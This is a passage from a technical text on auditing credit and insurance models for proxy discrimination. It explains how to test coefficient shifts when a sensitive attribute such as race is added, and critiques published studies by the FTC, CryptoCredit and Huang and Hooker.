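In the budgeting-course example, the slope of S on the course was 0.5 and the effect of S was 2. Their product, 1, equals the change in the course's coefficient from −1 to 0.

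This identity is arithmetic, so it holds in every sample and for any distribution of errors. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Equivalence of two least-squares estimators for indirect effects*, prove the same result for mediation analysis, which psychologists use to estimate how much of one variable's effect passes through another. The identity requires ordinary least squares with the same people in all three regressions. If a bank knows the race of only some borrowers and trains the reduced model on everyone, the difference between the coefficients also reflects the difference between the samples.

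A feature's coefficient shifts only if the feature is related to S and S helps predict the outcome, in both cases after accounting for the other features. For example, postcode may correlate with race on its own but have a δ of zero once income is in the regression. *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Collapsibility in Regression Models* (Clogg, Petkova and Shihadeh, 1992) treats the comparison as a question of "collapsibility", which means that leaving out a variable does not change the remaining coefficients.

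The full model gives S a single coefficient, γ, for everyone. If income predicts missed payments more strongly in one group than in the other, no single γ describes the gap between the groups. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences report *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models* (1997) recommends checking for this first by adding the product of the feature and the new variable, here S, to the full model. If the coefficient on the product is large enough to matter, the report advises against drawing any inference from the shift.

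### The variance of the shift

The variance of a difference between two estimates is

Var(ζ̂ᵢ − β̂ᵢ) = Var(ζ̂ᵢ) + Var(β̂ᵢ) − 2 Cov(ζ̂ᵢ, β̂ᵢ)

The two coefficient estimates covary because both models are trained on the same people. A sample with a few unusually unlucky high earners will raise the income coefficient in both, so the errors largely cancel when the auditor subtracts one coefficient from the other. The covariance would be zero if the models were trained on different people, such as one on men and another on women, the comparison that Paul Allison discusses in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*. In *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left than on the Right*, Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2019) study economists' habit of adding a control variable to see whether the main coefficient moves. They warn that two coefficients can differ significantly even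 when their separate standard errors make them look indistinguishable.

Statisticians have found the variance of the shift in three ways.

**Fixed regressors.** Suppose a new sample would contain people with the same features and the same S, and only the errors would change. Then δ̂ᵢ, which depends on nothing but X and S, would be the same number every time. All the variation in the shift would come from γ̂:

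Var(shift) = δ̂ᵢ² × Var(γ̂)

Clogg, Petkova and Haritou treated the regressors as fixed in a 1995 article on comparing coefficients between models.

**Random regressors.** A new sample of borrowers would really have different incomes, and a somewhat different relationship between income and race, so δ̂ᵢ would vary too. Allison's comment on the 1995 article dealt with this case, and the National Institute of Statistical Sciences adopted his formula:

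Var(shift) = δ̂ᵢ² × Var(γ̂) + γ̂² × Var(δ̂ᵢ)

This is a large-sample approximation. Mediation researchers use the same formula in the Sobel test, as *A cautionary note on the power of the test for the indirect effect in mediation analysis* explains. Random regressors are the better assumption for an auditor who wants to know about a lender's future applicants.

An estimator is efficient if no other unbiased estimator has a smaller variance. If γ is zero and the errors have equal variance, ζ̂ᵢ is efficient. β̂ᵢ is also unbiased but less precise, because the full model estimates an unnecessary coefficient. *Specification Tests in Econometrics* (Hausman, 1978) uses the fact that an efficient estimator is uncorrelated, in large samples, with its difference from an inefficient one. The working-paper version (Hausman, 1976) proves this by contradiction. If the two were correlated, adding a small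 multiple of the difference to the efficient estimator would give another unbiased estimator with a smaller variance.

It follows that β̂ᵢ is the sum of two uncorrelated parts, ζ̂ᵢ and the shift with its sign reversed, so their variances add up to Var(β̂ᵢ). Rearranging gives

Var(shift) = Var(β̂ᵢ) − Var(ζ̂ᵢ)

The auditor subtracts one variance from the other instead of adding them. The difference equals the fixed-regressor variance if both models use the same estimate of the error variance.

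If each model uses its own estimate of the error variance, subtracting the reduced model's coefficient variance from the full model's can give a negative number. With 1,000 borrowers, suppose the feature and the attribute S each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.1, γ is 0.2, and the full model's error variance is 1. The reduced model's error variance is then 1.04, because its errors include the omitted effect of S. The feature's coefficient has a variance of 0.00101 in the full model and 0.00104 in the reduced model, so the difference is negative. For comparing two common types of panel regression, the manual entry for Stata's *hausman* command recommends options that use one error variance for both models, which makes a negative result much less likely.

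Hausman's subtraction also fails if the error variance isn't constant, because ζ̂ᵢ is then no longer efficient. In that case, the auditor can use sandwich variances for γ̂ and δ̂ᵢ in Allison's formula.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank has 1,000 borrowers and one feature. The feature and S each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. β is 0.3, γ is 0.1 and the error variance is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every estimate equal its true value. The reduced model's coefficient is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, so the shift is 0.05.

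In the full model, only the part of the feature's variation that S does not explain helps to estimate β. That part is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so the variance of β̂ is 1/(1,000 × 0.75) = 0.00133. The variance of γ̂ is the same. In the reduced model, all of the feature's variation helps to estimate ζ, so the variance of ζ̂ is 1/1,000 = 0.00100.

| Treatment | Variance of the shift | Standard error | z | p-value |
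|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models wrongly treated as independent | 0.00133 + 0.00100 | 0.048 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Fixed regressors, or Hausman's subtraction | 0.00133 − 0.00100 | 0.0183 | 2.74 | 0.006 |
| Random regressors | 0.5² × 0.00133 + 0.1² × 0.00075 | 0.0185 | 2.71 | 0.007 |

The choice between fixed and random regressors hardly matters here, but assuming independence reverses the test's conclusion. An auditor who assumes independence needs a shift of about 0.095 to reject the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level. If the true shift is 0.05, fewer than 1 per cent of samples would produce one that large, while the correct test would reject the null hypothesis in about 78 per cent of samples.

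Some published fairness tests make this mistake, which is most serious for features weakly correlated with S. With one feature whose correlation with S is r, assuming independence inflates the standard error by a factor of √((2 − r²)/r²), which is 1.2 when r is 0.9, 2.6 when r is 0.5 and 14 when r is 0.1. The inflated standard error always makes a shift look less significant than it is, which favours the firm.

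### The same statistic for every feature

With fixed regressors, δ̂ᵢ appears in both the shift and its standard error, so it cancels:

δ̂ᵢγ̂ / (|δ̂ᵢ| × SE(γ̂)) = ± γ̂ / SE(γ̂)

The right-hand side is the ordinary t statistic on S in the full model. Every feature therefore has the same p-value, whether or not it is a plausible proxy for S, unless its δ̂ᵢ is exactly zero. With one sensitive attribute, the fixed-regressor test of a shift is the usual test of whether the coefficient on S is zero, and it cannot show which feature is the proxy.

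Suppose the bank uses a postcode score, whose correlation with S is 0.5, and years in the current job, whose correlation with S is 0.05. The two features are uncorrelated with each other and each have a variance of 1, and everything else is as before.

| Feature | δ̂ᵢ | Shift | z, fixed regressors | z, random regressors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode score | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.73 | 2.70 |
| Years in current job | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2.73 | 1.52 |

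Random regressors separate the two features because the uncertainty about δ̂ᵢ now counts. Pei and colleagues show that in large samples the three t statistics satisfy

1/t²(shift) = 1/t²(δ̂ᵢ) + 1/t²(γ̂)

The shift is therefore never more significant than the weaker of its two factors. For years in the job, the weaker factor is the link to S, with a t statistic of 1.83. This limit matters most when S is a strong predictor. A feature with no link to S in the population will almost always have a small link in the sample by chance. Its shift would be significant under the fixed-regressor test whenever S is significant, but usually not under the random-regressor test.

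The random-regressor statistics can still be nearly identical when every feature has a clear link to the added variable. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences modelled the disciplinary climate of 160 American schools from their sector (Catholic or public) and their students' average social class. Adding the share of students on an academic track moved the coefficient on sector from −1.322 to −1.077 and that on social class from −0.260 to 0.014. The shifts (reduced minus full) were therefore −0.245 and about −0.27. Both were about 2.6 standard errors from zero, and the added variable's t statistic was −2.71.

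To compare proxies, an auditor can instead look at the size of the shifts, multiplying each by its feature's standard deviation to put them on a common scale. In the bank's case, when S is left out, a one-standard-deviation difference in the postcode score changes the prediction by an extra 0.05 missed payments, ten times the extra change for a one-standard-deviation difference in years in the job. In the worked example with a single feature, the 95 per cent interval for the shift runs from 0.014 to 0.086.

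### Testing a product of two coefficients

A shift is zero if δᵢ, γ or both are zero. When both are zero, the random-regressor test rejects the hypothesis of no shift far less than 5 per cent of the time, as discussed in the previous section for products of coefficients in general.

The formula for the three t statistics explains why. Write z₁ for the t statistic on δ̂ᵢ and z₂ for the one on γ̂. The Wald statistic for the shift is

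W = z₁²z₂² / (z₁² + z₂²)

If z₁ and z₂ are both 2, each factor is significant at the 5 per cent level, but W is 2, below the critical value of 3.84. When z₁ and z₂ are equal, both must reach 2.77 for the test to reject.

A change of coordinates shows where the quarter of a chi-squared variable in the previous section comes from. If both true values are zero, z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Plot them as a point at distance R from the origin and angle φ, so that z₁ = R cos φ and z₂ = R sin φ. Then

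W = (R sin φ cos φ)² = ¼ (R sin 2φ)²

Every angle is equally likely, and doubling the angle does not change that. So R sin 2φ, like R sin φ, is standard normal, and W is a quarter of its square. *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* credits Glonek with proving that W has the same distribution even when the two estimates are correlated. It also warns that the standard bootstrap, which draws repeated samples of the original size from the data, may not give the correct error rate in such cases.

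The test still rejects too rarely when one coefficient is zero and the other is small but not zero. *Inference in group sequential designs with causal mechanisms* (2025) simulated clinical trials with 191 people per arm and tested whether the product of two coefficients, a and b, was zero. The product was zero in every case below, so a well-calibrated test would reject 5 per cent of the time.

| True a, with b = 0 | Sobel test rejects | Joint significance test rejects |
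|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.18% |
| 0.14 | 0.15% | 1.34% |
| 0.39 | 2.01% | 4.95% |
| 0.59 | 3.66% | 4.87% |

The *joint significance test* rejects only if both coefficients are individually significant. It is conservative when both are zero, since two independent 5 per cent tests both reject by chance only 0.25 per cent of the time. But its false-positive rate approaches 5 per cent much sooner than the Sobel test's, and its result is easy to explain. If there is too little evidence for a proxy, reporting separate tests of δᵢ and γ also shows which coefficient was not significant.

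### Testing all the shifts together

A bank's model with ten features has ten coefficient shifts, and an auditor may want a single test of whether they are all zero. The general Wald statistic from the previous section requires the inverse of the shifts' covariance matrix. With fixed regressors and one attribute, that inverse does not exist, because every shift is a fixed multiple of the same γ̂. Using a generalised inverse instead makes W equal to the square of S's t statistic, with one degree of freedom. In the worked example, W is 7.5, well above the threshold of 3.84. An auditor who used the threshold for ten degrees of freedom, 18.3, would miss the dependence.

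With random regressors the matrix has an inverse as long as γ̂ is not zero, and the joint statistic obeys the same rule as a single shift:

1/W = 1/W(δ̂) + 1/W(γ̂)

Here W(δ̂) tests whether the features jointly predict S, and W(γ̂) is the square of S's t statistic. Since W is always smaller than W(γ̂), the joint test cannot detect a dependence that the ordinary test on S misses. But it can pool weak links between the features and S. If ten uncorrelated features each have a δ̂ᵢ 1.5 standard errors from zero, none is significant on its own, but W(δ̂) is 10 × 1.5² = 22.5, with a p-value of 0.013. This is evidence that the features together carry information about S, though the auditor cannot tell which ones do.

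The joint W has no single correct threshold because it behaves like a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom if γ is zero and the features predict S well, but with ten degrees of freedom if every δᵢ is zero and S strongly predicts the outcome. The joint significance approach avoids this problem by comparing W(δ̂) with 18.3 and W(γ̂) with 3.84. Both must exceed their thresholds for the auditor to conclude that at least one coefficient shifts.

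### More than one attribute column

Race with several categories takes several columns, and an auditor may also want to add race and age together. Each shift is then a sum of products, one for each added column:

ζ̂ᵢ − β̂ᵢ = δ̂ᵢ₁γ̂₁ + δ̂ᵢ₂γ̂₂ + …

The features no longer share one t statistic, because the change in each feature's coefficient is a weighted sum of the γ̂s, with weights that differ by feature. If the regressors are fixed, the square of each feature's t statistic still cannot exceed the joint Wald statistic for all the γs.

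In *When Do Covariates Matter?*, Gelbach (2016) uses this sum to divide a shift among the added variables. He warns against adding them one at a time, because the order affects the result when the variables are correlated. In the school data, Catholic schools score 1.399 lower than public schools on a scale of disorder when no other variables are included. Adding social class reduces the gap to 1.322, and then adding the academic-track share reduces it to 1.077. In that order, social class accounts for 0.077 of the change and academic track for 0.245. The sum of products instead attributes 0.326 to academic track and −0.004 to social class, so social class explains almost none of the change once track is in the model. A bank that added age and then race could misjudge the contribution of each in the same way.

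Extra columns also affect how often the test rejects a true hypothesis. With m columns, each shift depends on 2m coefficients, all of which could be zero. For a single equation in this situation, Dufour and colleagues show that the usual 5 per cent threshold keeps false rejections below 5 per cent with up to six coefficients. Six coefficients correspond to three columns, which can encode four racial groups. With more columns, the test may produce too many false rejections.

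### Strong proxies and noisy records

The test has less power against the strongest proxies. If the correlation between the feature and S in the worked example were 0.95 instead of 0.5, the shift would almost double, to 0.095. But S would have little variation independent of the feature, so the standard error of γ̂ would rise from 0.037 to 0.101. Power would fall from 78 per cent to about 17 per cent, and the bank would need about 8,000 borrowers to reach 80 per cent. If the features determined S exactly, the full model would have no unique solution and the auditor could not run the test. Hausman notes that in specification tests generally, a standard error that is large relative to the estimate indicates a lack of power.

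Errors in the recorded attribute also weaken the test. Suppose the bank's record of S contains random noise with a variance of 0.75, equal to the variance in S that the feature does not explain. The noise halves γ̂ on average, which halves the shift to 0.025. The z statistic falls from 2.7 to 1.9, below the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level. The full model's coefficient on the feature is 0.325 on average, midway between the reduced model's 0.35 and the correct 0.30. A firm that used 0.325 as the corrected weight would keep half the proxy effect.

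Pei and colleagues therefore recommend moving the noisy variable to the left-hand side of the regression and testing δᵢ alone. Noise in an outcome makes the estimate less precise without shrinking it. In the bank's example, the t statistic on δ̂ falls from 18.3 to 12.9, which is still highly significant. In their calculations for 100 observations, with noise making up 85 per cent of the variation that the feature does not explain, the power of the shift test never exceeded 65 per cent, while the test of δᵢ rejected almost every time once δᵢ was about 2. When δᵢ was zero, the shift test falsely rejected in only about 1 per cent of simulations at a nominal 5 per cent level, a discrepancy that disappeared in larger samples.

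Their recommendation suits researchers who already believe that the added variable affects the outcome. A fairness auditor usually cannot assume this, because part of the audit is to establish whether race predicts repayment beyond the permitted features. A test of δᵢ alone would also flag the sickle-cell gene as a proxy for race in a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia.

The noise in real records may not be random either. If a bank guesses race from surnames and postcodes, its errors will be related to postcode, which may also be a feature in the model. The estimated δᵢ for postcode would then partly reflect how the bank guessed race, and a larger sample would not remove the distortion.

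## Three applications: insurance scores, census incomes and car premiums

Researchers have used coefficient shifts to study credit scores in car insurance, incomes in census records and the premiums of Illinois insurers. Their conclusions depend heavily on how they estimated the variance of the shift, and also depend on whether the regression's outcome was something that happened to a customer or a price that a firm set.

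### Credit scores and insurance claims

By 2007 every major American car insurer was using scores based on customers' credit histories to predict claims. A customer with late payments or heavy debts got a low score and usually paid more. Critics doubted that credit history had anything to do with driving and suspected that the scores stood in for race. In 2003 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, to test whether they were right by modeling insurance claims with controls for race and ethnicity.

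The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) is based on policies from 2000 and 2001 supplied by five insurers. Together they had 27 per cent of the market, according to the trade news site insideARM. The FTC took customers' race and ethnicity mainly from Social Security records and used the median income of their census tract in place of their own income. Half of the African Americans in the data had scores in the bottom 23 per cent of the overall distribution. Adding the scores to a model of claims raised the average predicted claims of African Americans by 10 per cent and those of Hispanics by 4.2 per cent.

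Within each racial and ethnic group, customers with lower scores generally cost insurers more, so the scores were not just a proxy for race. They could still be partly a proxy if race predicted claims after accounting for the other risk factors, as it did for three of the four main types of cover. Insurers paid 48 per cent more on African Americans' policies than on those of non-Hispanic whites for bodily injury, 43 per cent more for collisions, and 63 per cent more for "comprehensive" cover, which includes theft. For property damage to others, neither African Americans nor Hispanics differed significantly from non-Hispanic whites, so there was almost no racial or ethnic difference for the scores to reflect.

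The FTC then compared models with and without controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. It divided customers into tenths by score and estimated how much more the lowest tenth cost than the highest.

| Type of cover | Lowest tenth relative to highest, without controls | With controls | Fall in the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | 2.20 | 2.10 | 8% |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 | 10% |
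| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 | 22% |

For property damage, the lowest tenth looked slightly riskier with the controls than without them, which is the opposite of a proxy effect. These models multiply the effects of features instead of adding them, so the exact identity for linear shifts does not apply, although the reasoning behind it still does.

The FTC tested the changes by using 500 bootstrap resamples to compute a confidence interval for the difference between the two models' estimates. This properly accounts for the covariance between the estimates, provided that the analyst refits both models on every resample. The decreases for the lowest tenths were statistically significant.

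A ratio between tenths is a poor measure of what each group pays, so the FTC also built a hybrid model. It combined the effects of the scores from the model with controls and the effects of all other risk factors from the model without controls. The FTC left out the effects of race, then scaled up everyone's prediction so that total predicted claims matched total actual claims. In this model, using scores raised the predicted claims of African Americans by 8.9 per cent instead of 10, and those of Hispanics by 3.5 per cent instead of 4.2. The FTC took the differences, 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points, as the size of the proxy effect and concluded that it was small.

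Other risk factors had proxy effects of similar proportions. A measure of risk in the customer's area raised Hispanics' predicted claims by 3.3 per cent without the controls and 2.2 per cent with them, a reduction of a third. The controls reduced the effect of credit scores by a sixth.

Consumer groups objected that the FTC had answered the less important question. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center said that the FTC "downplays its own findings about the racial impact of insurance scoring". Of the 10 points, 1.1 are the proxy effect, which reflects a shift in the weight on the scores. The other 8.9 remain after correcting that weight, because African Americans have lower scores on average. The 1.1 points are the relevant figure for someone who thinks credit history is a legitimate basis for pricing, but anyone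 who disagrees will look at all 10. The FTC could not settle which view is right, since it found too little evidence to say why credit history predicts claims.

The 1.1 points are also an imprecise measure of the effect of race. The controls included neighbourhood income as well as race, so some of the shift may be due to income, and the FTC did not separate the two. The measure of local risk came from property-damage claims, which are a poor guide to car theft. African Americans and Hispanics were more often victims of car theft, so the race controls in the comprehensive model may have reflected the risk of living in a high-theft area. In that case, the 22 per cent fall overstates how much the scores acted as a proxy for race. One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, voted against the report because she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set".

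### Keeping a feature and correcting its weight

The FTC built its hybrid to measure a proxy effect. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a similar procedure as a way to make the predictions themselves. The firm trains the full model, so that each feature gets the coefficient it has when S is present. It then predicts for each person as if that person had the population's average value of S:

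Ŷ = xβ̂ + S̄γ̂

The last term is the same for everyone, so a person's own race or age has no effect on the prediction. The features keep their weights from the full model, so those weights no longer include any of S's effect. This is the linear version of the averaging remedy in the budgeting-course example.

The method reduces accuracy somewhat, but far less than banning the suspect feature would. For the bank's single feature from the previous section, with β = 0.3, γ = 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 with S and an error variance of 1, the full model's mean squared error is 1 and the reduced model's is 1.0075. Averaging S out gives 1.01, and deleting the feature along with S gives 1.13. Pope and Sydnor make the same comparison and claim that their method removes proxy effects while predicting better than banning contentious features outright. They illustrate it with data from Worker Profiling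 and Reemployment Services, an American programme that predicts which unemployed people are likely to use up their benefits.

Prince and Schwarcz, whose definition of proxy discrimination appeared earlier, include models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect features among their possible legal remedies. They also suggest requiring firms to collect and disclose data on protected characteristics. A firm cannot estimate γ without recording S, so the first proposal would require lenders that do not ask about race to start doing so.

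Correcting the weights also leaves most of the disparity in place. In the bank's example, people one unit apart in S differ in their average prediction by 0.175 under the reduced model and by 0.15 after averaging. The FTC had similar results when it tried to build better scores, including one built with controls for race and another based only on non-Hispanic white customers. No version it tried narrowed the racial differences in scores while still predicting claims well.

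### Age and marital status in census incomes

De Castro and colleagues, from MIT and the bank JPMorgan, take the opposite approach and remove the features that shift. They designed CryptoCredit for lenders whose modelling staff are not allowed to see sensitive attributes, and tried it on the Adult census data. Their linear model predicts whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. They trained it on 30,162 people, using 87 features, most of them yes-or-no columns for categories such as an occupation or a country of birth. Age is the sensitive attribute. The models with and without age were both right about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for always predicting a low income.

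The procedure tests one feature at a time:

1. Train the model on the permitted features, and train it again with the sensitive attribute added.
2. For each feature, square the difference between its two coefficients and divide by the sum of their squared standard errors. The result is W.
3. Flag the feature if W exceeds 3.9, the approximate 5 per cent threshold.
4. Remove the flagged features and start again, stopping when a round flags nothing.

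Two of the 87 features exceeded the threshold, both of them categories of marital status.

| Feature | Coefficient without age | Coefficient with age | W | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never married | −0.078 | −0.006 | 12.04 | 0.0005 |
| Widowed | 0.090 | 0.009 | 4.45 | 0.035 |

People who have never married tend to be young, and young people tend to earn less, so a model without age lowers the predicted income of the never-married. Widowed people tend to be older, so the model raises their predicted income. Only the result for the never-married remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold to allow for 87 tests.

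At this point, De Castro and colleagues kept marital status but merged its seven categories into "married" and "unmarried" and trained both models again. No coefficient changed significantly, and they concluded that the new model was "independent of the protected Age feature".

That conclusion does not follow, because their W makes the mistake described in the previous section. It sets the covariance between the two models' estimates to zero, so its failures to reject are weak evidence that nothing changed.

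The flagged features show how weak the test is when it assumes independence. Under the textbook assumptions behind these standard errors, a feature's W calculated this way can never exceed the ordinary Wald statistic on age in the full model. The never-married result therefore implies that age's statistic was at least 12.04. With fixed regressors, every feature's correct statistic equals the one on age, so all 87 shifts would have been significant, except for any feature with no link to age. With random regressors, some features would not be significant, but only those with weak links to age.

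The coefficient of one unflagged feature changed by more than that of the most significant feature. The coefficient for people recorded as a child of the householder went from −0.423 to −0.345, a change of 0.078, compared with 0.071 for the never-married coefficient. The child coefficient's W was only 1.16 because its standard error was more than three times that of the never-married coefficient. Adult children who live with their parents are presumably young, so this feature looks like the sort of proxy for age that an auditor would want to find.

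The master's degree coefficient changes even more when age enters the model, rising from 1.15 to 1.59 (W = 1.64), but this shift means very little because the features encode education twice. They include a column for each level except tenth grade, and a numerical code from 1 to 16 for the level. The code's coefficient fell from −0.065 to −0.121 when age was added. A master's degree is eight steps above tenth grade, so its full advantage over tenth grade is 1.1515 − 8 × 0.0646 = 0.63 without age and 1.5947 − 8 × 0.1214 = 0.62 with it. When features overlap like this, an auditor has to combine their coefficients before interpreting a shift.

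Even a perfect test that found no shifts would not show that the predictions are independent of age. Married people are older on average than people who have never married, so a model that raises predictions for married people will give older people higher predictions on average. The earlier example in which only income mattered had the same structure. To claim independence, de Castro and colleagues would have needed to compare the predictions for younger and older people. To find out only whether age still mattered given the other features, they could have tested the coefficient on age in the retrained full model.

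Another weakness of repeated removal is that features correlated with a deleted feature can take over its role. If a lender drops "never married", the column for householders' children may become a partial proxy for age in its place. The procedure must stop eventually, because each round that flags something leaves fewer features, but it may discard useful predictors along the way. Pope and Sydnor's method would have kept marital status and changed its weight.

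De Castro and colleagues also ran the first round with logistic regression and flagged nothing. The never-married coefficient went from −1.061 to −1.012, with a W of 0.21. They suggest that the logistic model did not learn the bias that the linear model learned. The test again assumed independent estimates, so it offers little support for that reading. Logistic coefficients are also harder to compare between models, for reasons the next section explains.

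CryptoCredit's more original contribution is a way to run such a test without showing the modellers anyone's age. It uses *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The lender's compliance team encrypts the customer records and keeps the only key. The modelling team trains the models on the encrypted records and sends back encrypted coefficients, which the compliance team decrypts and tests. The modellers learn the names of the features and which are sensitive, but see no values, so nobody's age can influence their choice of features.

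Training one logistic regression this way took about 45 minutes on an ordinary machine, of which the regression itself took only about three. The rest was spent refreshing the encrypted numbers, which otherwise become unusable after many calculations. The compliance team could do that step much faster with its key. Encryption hides the data from the modellers, but the W that the compliance team receives still assumes independence.

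### When the outcome is the firm's own price

Claims and incomes depend partly on luck. Two drivers with identical records can have different claims, and the error term in a regression represents that difference. Huang and Hooker instead study a regression whose outcome is the price that an insurer quotes. The same application sent to the same insurer at the same moment always gets the same quote, so the residual is the part of the insurer's price formula that the auditor's simpler regression fails to capture, rather than luck.

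The estimates still vary, because a different sample of applications would give different coefficients. The textbook variance is usually wrong because the residuals follow a pattern. If an insurer adds a large surcharge in a few territories where minority residents are concentrated, the residuals will be larger for minority areas. The sandwich variance allows for this. If the auditor has a quote for every case of interest, the coefficient has no sampling error and describes the price list itself.

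When an auditor regresses an insurer's prices on a few factors with and without race, a shift shows only that part of the apparent relationship between price and some factor can be attributed to race instead. Both regressions are the auditor's, and the insurer's formula stays the same. By contrast, when a bank trains a model on repayments with and without race, the shift shows how the bank's model would have changed if race had been available.

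### Premiums in Illinois

Huang and Hooker apply their methods to car insurance quotes from 34 insurers in 923 Illinois ZIP codes, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2017. Every quote is for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The sensitive attribute S is assigned by ZIP code and equals 1 in the 104 where at least half of the residents are not white. Average premiums were $482 in those ZIP codes and $356 elsewhere, a difference of 35.5 per cent. The state's figure for insurers' average losses was only 11.6 per cent higher in those ZIP codes than elsewhere.

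For each insurer, they regress the logarithm of the premium on S, on the logarithm of the state's loss figure ("state risk") and on an indicator for Chicago. The coefficient on S is their measure of conditional demographic parity. All 34 insurers charged between 9 and 43 per cent more in minority ZIP codes. At the sample's mean premium of $370, the gaps range from $34 to $158 a year.

The sandwich standard errors for these gaps were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the textbook ones, so an auditor could not have known in advance whether the correction would raise or lower them. The correction did not change the verdicts, because the gaps were large relative to either standard error. Huang and Hooker used an equivalence test, which requires the insurer to show that its gap is within a tolerance, and every insurer failed. The tolerance had two parts, and the stricter one, 5 per cent of the mean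 premium, decided the result. Judging by the confidence intervals, 17 of the 34 insurers would have met the looser part, which allows a price up to 25 per cent higher.

Their test for proxies asks whether the coefficient on state risk shifts when S enters the regression. If they treated the two regressions as independent, no insurer had a significant shift. With their own variance formula, which includes the covariance, all 34 did. For 16 of them the shift was also more than 10 per cent of the original coefficient, the minimum that Huang and Hooker had set for calling a factor a proxy. (The paper gives the number as 17 in two places, but its full results list 16.)

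They are right that the independence formula is far too cautious, but they attribute this to the fixed price formula. The problem is more general, since CryptoCredit's two sets of coefficients covaried even though its outcomes were random. They also describe Hausman's test as adding the two variances, when it subtracts one from the other.

Their replacement formula also has a problem. For a single regression, they estimate the variance from each feature multiplied by the residual, as the sandwich estimator requires, but for the shift they multiply each feature by the whole price. If an insurer quoted everybody $400, every coefficient except the intercept would be zero in any sample, so a shift could never vary. The formula would still give a positive variance, because a feature multiplied by 400 does vary.

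The formula's standard errors also depend on the currency unit. Quoting premiums in cents instead of dollars adds 4.6 to every logarithm and doesn't change any shift, yet it would raise the formula's standard errors by roughly 80 per cent. The published results look like what such a formula would produce. The standard error of the shift is between 0.0018 and 0.0023 for all 34 insurers, although the standard error of the coefficient on S varies more than fourfold.

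We can check the published shifts using the identity from the previous section, shift = δ̂ × γ̂, where δ̂ links state risk to S and γ̂ is the insurer's coefficient on S. All the insurers share the same ZIP codes, so δ̂ must be the same for each. Dividing each published shift by that insurer's γ̂ gives about 0.092 every time, so the shifts themselves are correct.

The standard errors fail the same check. Even if δ̂ were known exactly, the shift's standard error would be 0.092 times that of γ̂. That is 0.092 × 0.040 = 0.0037 for Farmers Automobile, well above the published 0.0022, and 0.0009 for Garrison, well below the published 0.0020.

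| Insurer | Gap per year | γ̂ divided by its standard error | Shift z, assuming independence | Shift z, Huang and Hooker | Shift as share of coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | $158 | 11.1 | 1.34 | 15.73 | 12.5% |
| Farmers Automobile | $127 | 7.4 | 1.07 | 12.59 | 22.2% |
| State Farm Mutual | $92 | 17.1 | 0.82 | 9.91 | 7.4% |
| USAA Casualty | $35 | 10.0 | 0.37 | 4.53 | 11.5% |
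| Garrison | $34 | 8.7 | 0.32 | 4.00 | 7.8% |

In reality δ̂ is uncertain too, and this matters more. The published averages and spreads imply that δ̂ is only about 2.7 standard errors from zero, a rough figure that ignores the Chicago indicator. If the errors in δ̂ and γ̂ are uncorrelated, a shift cannot be more significant than the weaker of its two factors, so no insurer's z could be much above 2.7. Combining the two factors gives a z of about 2.6 or 2.7 for every insurer, which is still significant at the 5 per cent level but far below 15.7.

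It also means that the 34 significant results are close to a single result repeated 34 times, because each depends on the same weak link between state risk and the racial make-up of the same ZIP codes. If that link arose by chance, so did all 34 shifts. Neighbouring ZIP codes may also share an insurer's territory and its rates, in which case the 923 observations contain less information than 923 independent ones would.

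The 10 per cent rule picks out an odd set of firms. Huang and Hooker flag USAA Casualty, which has one of the smallest racial gaps, at $35 a year, but not State Farm Mutual, whose gap is $92 and whose shift is more than twice as large in absolute terms. This happens because the rule divides the shift by the firm's risk coefficient, which is much smaller for USAA Casualty. A 10 per cent rise in state risk goes with a rise of about 0.7 per cent in its premium, compared with about 2.8 per cent in State Farm's. A firm could therefore avoid the flag by making its prices respond more strongly to risk, without narrowing the gap between minority and white areas.

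Huang and Hooker report that the insurance industry had already disputed ProPublica's analysis, arguing that the state's loss figure is a poor substitute for each insurer's own estimate of risk. The figure averages the losses of all insurers from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes date from 2017. The objection is reasonable, for the same reason that measuring income roughly was a problem in the bank example. If minority ZIP codes are riskier in ways that the state's figure misses, the coefficient on S will absorb the difference, and both the gap and the shift will look larger than they should. The data are insufficient to determine how much of the gap this explains. Even if the insurers' own risk factors explained all of it, those factors might themselves be proxies.

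The results also describe ZIP codes rather than individuals, since a white teacher in a minority ZIP code gets the same quote as a Black teacher next door. Because the imaginary customer always has excellent credit, the quotes leave out whatever credit scores add to the difference between groups, the effect the FTC studied. Huang and Hooker present the Illinois figures to illustrate their method, not as a finding against any insurer. A regulator with access to individual policies could include each insurer's approved rating factors and test more than one possible proxy.

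## Logistic regression and machine-learning models

Adding S to a linear regression shifts a feature's coefficient only if the feature is related to S. In a logistic regression, the coefficient can shift even when the two are unrelated, so a shift doesn't show that the feature was a proxy for S.

### A shift without a proxy

Suppose a bank's approval decisions depend on S and on one feature X, which is 1 for applicants with a guarantor. S splits the applicants into two equal groups, and guarantors are equally common in both. For applicants without a guarantor, the log odds of approval are −2 when S is 0 and +2 when S is 1. A guarantor adds 1 to the log odds in either group, so the coefficient on X in the full model is 1. These log odds give the following approval rates.

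| | S = 0 | S = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantor | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| Guarantor | 0.269 | 0.953 | 0.611 |

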